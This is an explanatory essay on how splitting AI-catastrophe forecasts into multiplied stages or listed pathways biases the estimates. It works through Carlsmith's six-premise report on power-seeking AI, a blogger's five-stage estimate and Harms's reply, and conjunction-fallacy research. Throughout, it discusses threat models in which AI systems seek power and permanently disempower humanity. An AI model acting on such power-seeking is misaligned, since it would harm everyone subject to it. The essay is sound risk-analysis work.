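The size of the shift also depends on whether the two people disagreed about the stages that happened. If both expected companies to build very capable AI, the sceptic learns nothing about whose judgment is better when they build it. Even a correct prediction on a disputed stage may not show better judgment about the next one. Someone can be right that AI will improve quickly because he understands computer chips, and still have no special insight into whether engineers can control the result. The argument is strongest when a person's answers at several stages depend on one belief, such as "difficult technical problems usually get solved in time".

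### Routes that skip a stage

An event may not need every stage on the list. Yudkowsky did not think this mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital notes that Trump collected enough delegates to avoid any fight at the convention, so he never had to pass the sixth stage. Dropping that stage would have doubled Silver's estimate from 1.6% to 3.1%. At worst, wrongly treating a stage as necessary multiplies the estimate by that stage's probability, which here was 50%.

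Leaving out a completely separate route can distort the estimate more, especially when the listed route is very unlikely. Suppose the stages multiply to 0.4% and a forecaster has overlooked an exclusive route with a probability of 2%. The correct total is 2.4%, six times her estimate. If the stages had multiplied to 30%, the same omission would only have lowered her estimate from 32% to 30%.

Kaufman deliberately modeled only one way cryonics could work, in which future scientists would scan his brain and run it on a computer. He thought there was less than a 0.1% chance that they would revive his body instead, because the chemicals used in freezing are so toxic. Other suggestions, such as copies of him in parallel universes, seemed even less likely to him.

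Carlsmith gave a similar defence. He treats the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, but he doubted that catastrophes in which some premise is false made up more than about half of the total risk. If he is right, including them would at most roughly double his estimate. Whether an omission matters therefore depends on the model, and a critic has to identify the omitted route to catastrophe and estimate its probability.

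### Probabilities that stay near the middle

Yudkowsky's last criticism is that people avoid extreme probabilities. After Trump's first four victories, a 74% chance of the nomination required something like a 90% chance of getting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning at the convention. Those figures might have sounded overconfident without a prediction market to support them. Someone who won't give probabilities that high can make almost any event look improbable by adding stages. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to add them.

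As the comparison of three steps with nine showed, whether this habit lowers the product depends on the true values. Suppose again that a forecaster moves every answer one fifth of the way towards 1/2:

answer = 0.8 × true probability + 0.1

If six stages each have a true probability of 95%, their product is 74%. The forecaster gives 86% for each, so her product is only 40%. If each true probability is 20%, she gives 26% for each, and her product is almost five times too high, although both products are tiny (0.03% instead of 0.006%). If each true probability is exactly 50%, her product has no error.

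Real models usually mix likely and unlikely stages, and one unlikely stage can determine whether the final estimate is too high or too low. With five stages at 95% and one at 5%, the true product is 3.9%. The forecaster turns the 5% into 14%, nearly tripling it, but lowers each 95% by only about a tenth. Her final estimate of 6.6% is therefore too high, even though five of her six answers were too low. It would take eleven stages at 95% to cancel the effect of the one at 5%.

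The product of a person's stage estimates should be compared with the probability she would give if asked about the whole event directly, since she would avoid extremes there too. The table assumes this tendency is equally strong in every answer and divides the event into equally likely stages.

| True probability of the event | Direct estimate | Product of six stages | Product of 24 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
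| 90% | 82% | 48% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 4% |
| 10% | 18% | 7% | 1% |
| 1% | 11% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The first two rows support Yudkowsky, because splitting a likely event into stages makes the estimate much less accurate. In the last row, six stages give almost exactly the right answer, while the direct estimate is about eleven times too high. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is very unlikely can therefore argue that a moderate number of stages helps people express a small probability accurately. But with 24 stages, the estimate is too low in every row.

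This helps explain a confusing argument among readers of Yudkowsky's post. One reader worried more about overconfidence than about people being too cautious, and others replied that multiplying stages produces overconfidence. A forecaster can be underconfident about every stage and still end up with an extreme overall probability.

People can give high probabilities to individual stages. The 2026 essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* considers eleven claims, any of which would prevent an AI catastrophe if true. Examples are "AI won't be a physical threat" and "Superalignment is a tractable problem", meaning that people can find a way to control AI much smarter than themselves. Catastrophe requires all eleven claims to be false. The essay's initial estimate is 42%, which corresponds to an average of about 92% per stage. It then gives 60% weight to superforecasters' much lower estimate,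 which lowers the total to 17.42%.

A year earlier, the same writer multiplied the probabilities of the stages and got 37.5%, then made adjustments that lowered the estimate to 3.38%. The low estimate therefore had little to do with the number of stages.

### Does catastrophe or survival need everything to go right?

Nate Soares and the forecaster Eli Lifland reviewed Carlsmith's report and objected to its conjunctive structure. Soares thought it might be more natural to treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. He also observed that people hesitate to give premises very high probabilities because doing so feels overconfident.

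Lifland compared the problem to a strategy board game, where players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly sure of winning. For AI, one would be a world where no one is going to deploy a system that takes power from humanity. He worried that people reading a chain of premises picture one dangerous system and ask whether it would succeed, and may forget that humanity also has to survive the systems that other developers build later.

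Suppose the stages for one developer multiply to a 5% chance of catastrophe, and ten developers each build a comparable system. If their risks are independent, the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all use the same methods and would share any undiscovered flaw, they may succeed or fail together, and the total could stay close to 5%. A shared cause makes it more likely that all the stages in one chain occur, but less likely that at least one of several developers causes a catastrophe, than if the risks were independent.

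Carlsmith replied that asking how to reach a good future would be too broad, since it would include misuse, dangers unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely mediocre. He agreed that a state in which no one deploys such systems is important. Lifland accepted that other dangers were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

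A complete and consistent model gives the same answer whether the analyst calculates the probability of catastrophe or of survival, since the two sum to one. In practice, the two methods can give different answers because people are reluctant to give high probabilities. If survival requires six safeguards that each work with probability 95%, the true chance of catastrophe is 26%, but a forecaster who says 86% for each safeguard gets 60%. The same reluctance can make a likely catastrophe look unlikely when the forecaster multiplies the stages that lead to it.

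Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works, gives an example of this reversal. Someone could ask whether humanity will survive AI in 2026, then in 2027 given that it survived 2026, and so on for a hundred years. Nobody knows much about a distant year such as 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving it might sound reasonable. But a 99% chance every year implies a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century. So reversing the layout shows a forecaster's assumptions but doesn't remove the bias.

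### A forecast of less than 1%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplies the probabilities of stages to estimate the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will transform society by 2043. The forecast covers only the arrival of transformative AGI, but many models of AI catastrophe begin with a stage like this. The three charges have very different implications for a forecast this low.

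If forecasters avoid extreme probabilities, the product would be only a little too low unless there were a great many stages. Ten equal stages that multiply to 1% have probabilities of 63% each. If a forecaster had moved each one a fifth of the way towards 1/2, the true values would be 66%, and the corrected product would be only 1.7%. With twenty equal stages, the same correction would raise 1% to about 6%. A single very unlikely stage can make the product too high instead. If one of the ten stages has a probability of 15% and the other nine are equal, the same correction lowers the product from 1% to about 0.8%.

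A shared cause could make a much larger difference. Suppose again that each of the ten stages has a 63% chance of success, but that this figure is an average over two equally likely worlds. In one, progress is easy and each stage has a 90% chance. In the other, progress is hard and each has a 36% chance. The chance that all ten stages succeed is then 17%. Faster progress in AI research could plausibly make several technical obstacles easier at once, so a critic of the forecast should focus on how much success at one stage should raise confidence in the next. A defender can answer that the stage probabilities already include this effect, and the dispute is then about particular technical obstacles.

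The objection about missing routes depends on how strictly transformative AGI is defined. If the definition requires AI to be cheap and widely used, the forecast needs a stage for cheap hardware. A catastrophe may not need that stage, because an expensive system that only a few organisations can run might still be dangerous. An analyst who copied the figure of less than 1% into a catastrophe model could therefore make catastrophe look too unlikely, even if the forecast was sound.

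### A five-stage estimate of 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, gave a five-stage estimate in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Harms published a detailed reply in 2026 and checked his account of the stages with the blogger. Each stage is a way humanity could escape, and each probability assumes the earlier escapes failed.

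| Possible escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better methods of alignment solve the problem | 70% | 30% |
| A frightening near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities of failure multiply to 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because the probabilities were conditional. The blogger also argued that the case differs from Silver's, because Trump would very likely pass the later stages if he had passed the early ones, whereas a misaligned AI that gave no warning wouldn't necessarily kill everyone.

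Harms replies that stating the condition is easier than applying it. The third escape should count only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet the blogger was optimistic about it partly because developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the behaviour its trainers want. Harms regards this as double counting, since the second escape already relied on reinforcement learning.

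The strength of that criticism depends on what "ordinary training" includes. Harms had taken it to mean reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model is trained using people's ratings. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader argued that the blogger meant current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that his criticism of the second escape may have been too narrow. But the broader meaning makes double counting more likely, because the third escape then covers only methods that developers have not yet adopted.

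To see how much a shared cause could matter here, suppose alignment is either easy, so that each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, or hard, so that each has a 70% chance, and that easy is twice as likely as hard. Before any attempt, the chance of failure is 30%, as in the table. If ordinary training fails, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 33% to 78%, and the chance that better methods also fail rises from 30% to 57%. Replacing the second 30% in the estimate with 57% raises the result from 2.6% to 4.9%. The blogger may have already made some of this adjustment, so the true correction could be smaller.

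Harms also lists routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out. A person could use a well-controlled AI to commit an atrocity, one rogue system could do enormous damage in a world where most systems were safe, or people could gradually lose power to AI without any single attack. Bentham's Bulldog had given misuse a separate probability of 8%, about three times the 2.6% for misalignment. The two figures are consistent because the 2.6% covers only one kind of catastrophe, but it would be badly misleading as an estimate of every AI catastrophe.

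Harms's third complaint is that the blogger took an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general estimate that ignores the details of the case, and treated uncertainty about many steps as a reason for a low total. That may be poor reasoning, but a general pull towards 50% would not explain the 2.6%, because it would have raised the three of the five failure probabilities that are below 50%. If each probability had been pulled one fifth of the way towards 50%, reversing this would give failure probabilities of 100%, 25%, 25%, 37.5% and 87.5%, and their product would fall to 2.1%. To show that the estimate is too low, a critic has to argue that alignment is harder than the blogger thinks, or that the failures are more closely connected.

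Multiplying stages can also make catastrophe look more likely, as the argument about near misses shows. Harms says that for this escape to work, the AI must be frightening, and people must notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He borrows an example from the blogger's own review, in which five steps at 80% each multiply to about one in three, and concludes that 60% is far too confident. Using 33% in the table would raise the overall estimate to 4.4%.

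One reader of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* objected that catastrophe requires every stage to happen, so survival needs only one escape. That is correct for the model as a whole, but a single escape can still have several requirements of its own, as Harms says this one does. His own criticism also applies to his calculation, because its five steps share causes. An incident frightening enough for everyone to notice would make a united response more likely, so 80% at every step may be too low.

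Harms would prefer only two stages, one for whether people build superintelligent AI and one for whether things turn out fine if they do. He would move bans and near misses into the first stage and combine every kind of alignment success in the second. Combining just the blogger's two alignment stages, each with a 70% chance of success, gives a 91% chance that one of them succeeds (1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91). A reader who would accept each 70% might question the combined 91%. If that reader preferred 80%, the overall estimate would more than double, to 5.8%.

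A model with only two stages gives people fewer chances to count the same reason twice, but its second stage has to cover a very large question. Harms thinks anyone who puts the chance of doom, if people build superintelligence, below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, whereas the blogger's figures imply 2.9%. Using fewer stages makes this disagreement easier to see but can't show which of them is right.

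## Do lists of pathways and vivid scenarios make AI catastrophe look too likely?

A detailed story about an AI takeover can seem more likely than it is because its steps fit together well, and a list of pathways can inflate the total probability if people overrate each pathway slightly. For example, if ten independent pathways each have a true probability of 1%, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%, but a forecaster who moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards 50% gets 46%.

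These arguments reverse Yudkowsky's complaint about multiplying stages. If people overrate a vivid story when they judge it as a whole, splitting it into stages may lower the estimate to where it should be. But the experiments on vivid stories mostly show that people's answers are inconsistent, not which answer is wrong. And a list may be long because there really are many ways for things to go wrong.

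### The conjunction fallacy

Two events can't both happen more often than either one happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) define the conjunction fallacy as judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In their best-known problem, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. Most of them (85%) chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

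Some students might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked others to compare the feminist bank teller with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still rated the narrower description as more likely. Training in statistics helped, but in a group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error with the original two statements.

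The word "probability" doesn't seem to be the problem either. In another experiment, students chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, so it could only appear if the shorter one did too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, which looks more typical of a mostly green die.

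Tversky and Kahneman argue that people often judge probability by resemblance, and Linda seems much more like a feminist than a bank teller. A causal link can also make two things together seem more likely than one of them alone. In one problem, 58% of students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, the error rate fell to 29%.

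Experts made this error too. The researchers gave 103 physicians in internal medicine short cases, such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank the symptoms each patient might have by how likely they were. Across five cases, an average of 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the question, 60 said they had allowed for the patient having other symptoms too, so the error did not come from misreading it.

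### Forecasts with a cause attached

The experiments closest to AI forecasting concern events in the following year. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about a flood, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about politics and oil. Most of the Istanbul group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. In each experiment, one group estimated the probability of an outcome alone, and another estimated the probability of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives geometric means, a kind of average that suits answers spread over several powers of ten.

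| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes such a flood: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland and relations are suspended: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

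Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. In similar problems, they found that naming a cause raised the probability people gave the event when the cause explained the event well, seemed fairly likely and did not come to mind immediately. An unfamiliar but plausible mechanism for an AI catastrophe could easily meet all three conditions.

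The forecasters gave the invasion scenario more than three times the probability of the broader event. The inconsistency is larger if relations could also have been suspended for reasons other than an invasion. If those reasons accounted for half the probability of a suspension, the forecasters should have given the broader event 0.94%, nearly seven times what they gave it.

This doesn't show that 0.47% was too high. The forecasters who judged the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low and the scenario reminded the other group of a real danger. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also gave a higher median when the question named a failure of human control, and it is also unclear which of their figures was more accurate. So the conjunction fallacy is a good reason not to rate a story as more likely than an event it includes, but it is much weaker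 evidence that forecasts based on stories are too high.

Asking about the parts first makes answers more consistent. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. When students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, only 31% made this error. Asking for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage, without that first step, reduced the error rate to 25%, and making both changes reduced it to 11%. A forecaster who estimates each step of an AI scenario before judging the whole might also be more consistent.

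But the students were counting men in a survey, and stories about people and motives are harder to turn into counts. The arguments and bets that Tversky and Kahneman tried on the Linda problem had much less effect. They also point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the error rates don't show how common the fallacy is in ordinary forecasting.

### Judging a combination as a whole

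People may also misjudge the probability of a combination of events even when they know the probability of each one. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973), people chose between a bet on one simple event and a bet on a combination of events. Their choices supported the hypothesis that people's estimates for a combination stay too close to the probabilities of the individual events, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a series happens and underestimate the chance that at least one does.

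The marble bets described earlier come from this research. They show the direction of the error but not its size. Someone who thought seven red draws in a row had a 51% chance, instead of the true 48%, would choose the same bet as someone who thought they had an 80% chance.

The finding may support people who think vivid stories exaggerate the risk, since a story is a series of events that must all happen. But it could also mean that people underrate the risk, because anyone who overrates the chance that everything goes to plan underrates the chance that something goes wrong, and many worried researchers describe AI catastrophe as something going wrong.

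Suppose that a takeover requires six stages, each with a 90% probability given the earlier ones. The true probability is 53%, but someone who starts from 90% and adjusts only two thirds of the way says 65%, which overstates the danger. Now suppose that survival requires six independent safeguards to all work, and each has a 95% chance of working. The chance that at least one fails is 26%. Someone who starts from the 5% chance that a particular safeguard fails, and again adjusts two thirds of the way, says 19%, so the same habit now understates the danger.

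Tversky and Kahneman argue that scenarios in general favour a plan's success over its failure, because a plan can fail in many ways that each seem unlikely. A story in which an AI system carries out a plan to seize power would then seem too likely, but so would a story in which a company carries out its plan to keep the system safe.

### Ten pathways at 1% each

In the marble bets, people knew the probability of each draw but combined them badly. Nobody knows the probability of each pathway to AI catastrophe. If people overestimate each one, the total will be too high even though the arithmetic is easy and they do it correctly. Some critics call this the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy.

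Suppose there are ten independent pathways, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Now suppose a forecaster moves each answer one tenth of the way towards 1/2:

answer = 0.9 × true probability + 0.05

She gives each pathway 5.9% instead of 1%, and the total becomes

1 − 0.941¹⁰ = 46%

Most of this comes from her habit of giving even impossible pathways 5%, rather than from the pathways themselves. If all ten were impossible, her combined probability would still be 40%.

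The number of pathways affects the estimate even if the danger stays the same. In the next table, the true total is always 9.6%, divided equally among independent pathways, and the forecaster has the same habit throughout.

| Number of pathways | True probability of each | Her answer for each | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a direct estimate) | 9.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.4% | 18% |
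| 5 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 30% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 67% |

An analyst who splits "misuse" into cyberattacks, biological weapons and sabotage could therefore raise the total without finding any new danger. The total is inflated most when the list contains many rare pathways. But with two pathways at 80% each, the true total is 96%, and her habit lowers it slightly, to 95%.

However, a forecaster with this habit could never answer below 5%, and many people do. If she moved only one hundredth of the way towards 1/2, she would give each of the ten pathways 1.5%, and the total would be about 14%. That is still too high by almost half, but far below 46%. The habit can also have little effect on someone who thinks in odds, or who compares each pathway with other rare events before answering.

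People seldom write down ten probabilities and combine them. More often, someone calls the case for catastrophe "disjunctive", lists several pathways and leaves the audience to form an impression of the total. Listeners then have no individual estimates to question. Without a calculation, they may also underestimate the combined risk, as Bar-Hillel found people tend to do when judging the chance that at least one of several events will happen.

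### When pathways overlap

The 9.6% is calculated as if the pathways were independent. AI pathways probably aren't, because several may require the same highly capable system or the same failure by governments. One disaster may also count under two headings, such as misuse and loss of control.

For example, suppose every pathway requires AI systems to become powerful enough to threaten everyone, and there is a 10% chance they do. If they do, each of the ten pathways independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each pathway still has an overall probability of 1%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe is 0.10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 6.5%.

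| How the ten pathways are related | Total if each is 1% | Total if each is 5.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 10% | 59% |
| Independent | 9.6% | 46% |
| All require one condition that has a 10% probability | 6.5% | 10% |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% | 5.9% |

Because every pathway requires the shared condition, their combined probability can't exceed the probability of that condition, however much each pathway is overrated. An analyst who treats the pathways as independent loses that limit. This is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of stages as if they were independent, except that here it makes catastrophe look too likely.

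However, overlap between pathways can't reduce the total probability of catastrophe below that of the most likely pathway. If a critic accepts that one of ten pathways has a 5% probability, the total is at least 5%, no matter how much the other nine overlap with it.

### What happened when political experts imagined scenarios

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tracked political experts' forecasts for about 20 years. LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, describes exercises in which experts thought through different ways events could unfold. Organisations use such exercises to make overconfident people consider alternatives.

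Imagining a scenario made experts think it was more likely. The probabilities they gave to the different ways a scenario might happen could add up to more than the probability they gave the scenario itself, and their probabilities for alternative scenarios could add up to well over 100%. Adding detail inflated the probabilities further. The inflation was also greater for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same, and greater among specialists than among educated people judging events outside their field.

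Tetlock divided forecasters into "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who use many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters on average, but the scenario exercises affected them more. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during it. According to LeCompte, limited evidence suggests that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially for foxes.

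The foxes' openness seems to have both helped and hurt them. After a wrong forecast, they changed their views by 59% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19%. But the same openness may also lead people to change their views in response to a story that contains no evidence.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who were strongly committed to a theory and preferred settled explanations were more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone another way. Such experts would presumably also be harder to persuade with an imagined future, whether or not it deserved attention.

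Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Suppose an expert gives 70% to the present situation continuing and 15% to each of two kinds of change. After an exercise that teaches her no new facts, she gives them 65%, 40% and 45%, which add up to 150%. Rescaling produces 43%, 27% and 30%, which are consistent, but the total for change has risen from 30% to 57%.

People who write detailed scenarios of AI takeover are specialists imagining change, the group that Tetlock's results suggest is most at risk. But sceptics can also persuade themselves, for example by imagining in detail how AI progress will stall or how governments will shut down a dangerous system. And a specialist who had never considered how an AI system could obtain money or computers might learn from a scenario that explains it.

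### Do the causes of extinction add up to more than the total?

If listing separate causes inflates people's estimates, surveys that ask for both the total risk and the risk from each cause might show it. Two well-known surveys of extinction risk don't, at least in their medians.

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate for human extinction before 2100 was 19%. The medians for individual causes included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom), 4% for all wars and 2% for the biggest engineered pandemic. The medians for all eight listed causes add up to 17.6%, or 16.6% without the 1% for nuclear war, which was already counted under all wars.

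In FRI's 2022 tournament, specialists gave a median probability of 3% to extinction caused by AI, about 1% to extinction caused by pathogens, and 0.55% to extinction caused by nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI, about 0.01% for pathogens, and 0.07% for nuclear war.

| Survey | Sum of the medians for these causes | Median for extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's participants | 17.6% | 19% |
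| FRI's specialists | About 4.6% | 6% |
| FRI's superforecasters | About 0.5% | 1% |

In every row, the probabilities for the individual causes add up to less than the total. Consistent people would produce this pattern if they reserved some probability for other causes, although the superforecasters' medians would leave more than half of the total for causes not included here. Their total of 1% may instead reflect a reluctance to write anything smaller when a question covers every danger.

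But medians can't show whether individuals were consistent, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. In this hypothetical survey, three forecasters divide extinction risk among three mutually exclusive causes, and all three are consistent.

| Forecaster | AI | Pandemic | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Second | 4% | 0% | 4% | 8% |
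| Third | 0% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The medians for the causes add up to 12%, so the group appears to have inflated the parts although no forecaster did. Medians can also hide inflation. Suppose each of three forecasters gives 9% to a different one of the three causes, 0% to the other two, and 6% to extinction overall. Each forecaster's causes add up to more than their overall estimate, but the median for every cause is zero, so the medians for the causes add up to less than the median overall estimate.

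This second pattern could plausibly occur in surveys of extinction risk, where one specialist may worry mainly about AI and another mainly about pandemics. Comparing each person's answers would avoid the problem. Averages would also help if the causes were mutually exclusive, because they add up in the same way as individual answers. But in a small group, one person who answers 90% can dominate the average.

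Even comparing each respondent's own answers would require categories that don't overlap. If AI helps someone build a biological weapon, a respondent could reasonably count the resulting extinction under both AI and pandemics. Her probabilities for the separate causes might then add up to more than her total for extinction without being inconsistent. Respondents who saw all the questions together could also have adjusted their answers to add up, which would hide an effect that appears when different people answer each question.

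### Pathways that really are missing

A list can also raise an estimate by including a real route to catastrophe that a chain of stages had missed. Adding that route corrects the estimate, so a forecaster can't dismiss the higher total as inflated just because the list is longer.

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's six required premises with a 2022 essay by Soares, *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. In Soares's model, any one of several conditions can cause an existential catastrophe. The essay develops his earlier objection to Carlsmith that survival may be the outcome that needs many things to go right. On this view, a chain of stages describes only one way to fail, so the low probability found by multiplying the stages together is a poor guide to the total risk.

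Suppose a good outcome requires four things, such as a technical solution, a careful developer, enough time and no reckless competitor. If each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of getting all four is 24%, and the chance of failure is 76%. Someone who looks at each requirement separately could find the situation fairly encouraging, even though their own estimates imply that failure is likely.

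Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages can also be made against Soares's structure. The four requirements may share a cause, such as a generally competent response by governments and companies. Suppose the response is equally likely to be competent, giving each requirement a 95% chance of being met, or incompetent, giving each a 45% chance. Each requirement still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four are met is now 43%, so the chance of failure is 57%. A critic could also argue that one of the requirements isn't necessary, or that Soares has overlooked a route to survival.

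Calling a risk disjunctive doesn't establish that it is high. Ten independent pathways with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each give a total of about 0.1%. Soares needs to show that at least some of the conditions are likely, and that they aren't all descriptions of the same failure.

The Forum page describes conjunctive and disjunctive models as simplifications and gives a mixed model, in which disaster follows if two conditions hold together or a third holds alone. Suppose the three conditions are independent, with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 3%. The first two have a 10% chance of holding together, so the total probability of disaster is 12.7%. A purely conjunctive model, which requires all three conditions, would give 0.3%, while a purely disjunctive model, in which any one is enough, would give 61%. The main question is what each condition can cause without the others, and experts could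 debate that before anyone gives a probability.

### Errors that affect every stage

Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can also make catastrophe look too likely, if the forecaster makes the same mistake at each stage. For example, if she overestimates how powerful AI systems will become, she may also overestimate the chances that companies will want to deploy them, that the systems will cause serious damage and that humans will fail to stop them. If she doubles the true probability at each of six stages, the product is 64 times too high. If each true probability is 30%, she would get 4.7% instead of 0.07%.

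In Yudkowsky's argument, the events share a cause, and ignoring it makes the product of their probabilities too low. When a forecaster's errors share a cause, the product can be too high or too low. If she underestimates how powerful AI will become, and so makes each of six probabilities half what it should be, her product will be 64 times too low. Unrelated errors would partly cancel, but errors that come from one mistaken belief are all in the same direction.

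One badly wrong stage is enough to ruin the estimate. If her probabilities for five stages are correct but she gives 80% to a sixth whose true probability is 1 in 1,000, her estimate is 800 times too high.

Sceptics think this could easily happen with the stage at which AI defeats humanity. Such a defeat has never happened, so its true probability might be close to one or close to zero, and 80% is only one of many values a forecaster could choose. She might choose a high figure because more intelligent species have dominated less intelligent ones. A critic might choose a much lower figure because the side with far more weapons, people and resources usually wins a war. Neither comparison fits well, since no species has ever been able to design its rival's mind.

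Changing the layout doesn't remove this kind of error. If the forecaster overestimates AI's power, she will probably think the stages in a chain, the pathways in a list and the catastrophe as a whole are more likely than they are. Her estimates could agree closely with one another and all be too high.

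## What did people answer when the same AI catastrophe was estimated in stages and as a whole?

Most people who estimated the same AI catastrophe in stages and as a whole gave figures that agreed, probably because they calculated the figure for the whole by multiplying their figures for the stages. The best evidence comes from reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which splits the catastrophe into six premises. Nine reviewers gave a probability for every premise and for the whole catastrophe. For eight of them, the probability of the whole was almost exactly the product of the probabilities for the premises. The same was true of 13 of the 17 superforecasters whose answers allow the comparison.

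Four of the five people whose figures differed gave the catastrophe as a whole a higher probability than their estimates for the stages implied. Yudkowsky's argument about multiplying stages predicts a gap in that direction. But five people are too few to support a conclusion, and two of them may have misread the question.

### Six premises and a product of 5%

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He calls the dangerous systems "APS", for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having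 power over people.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
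| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5%. He tried to make each probability conditional on the earlier premises. For the fourth, he reasons that if the second and third are true, companies are probably building systems that would misbehave but are tempting to use, which makes serious damage much more likely. He leaves a 35% chance that smaller accidents prompt a response in time, that the systems have limited abilities, or that companies and governments avoid such a damaging mistake.

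He gives the fifth premise 40%, by similar reasoning. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of humans losing control, but he thinks the world is already in trouble if AI has been allowed to do that much damage.

We can't tell from these figures whether he adjusted far enough. If the right values for the fourth and fifth premises were 80% and 60%, the total would be 9.5%, nearly double his estimate. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had revised.

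### Carlsmith's own checks for bias

Carlsmith discusses three dangers Yudkowsky raises about estimating in stages: people may adjust too little for earlier premises, avoid very high probabilities, and overlook catastrophes that skip a premise. He replies that a single estimate, or an argument with very few premises, can make it hard to see how many things have to happen. A bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

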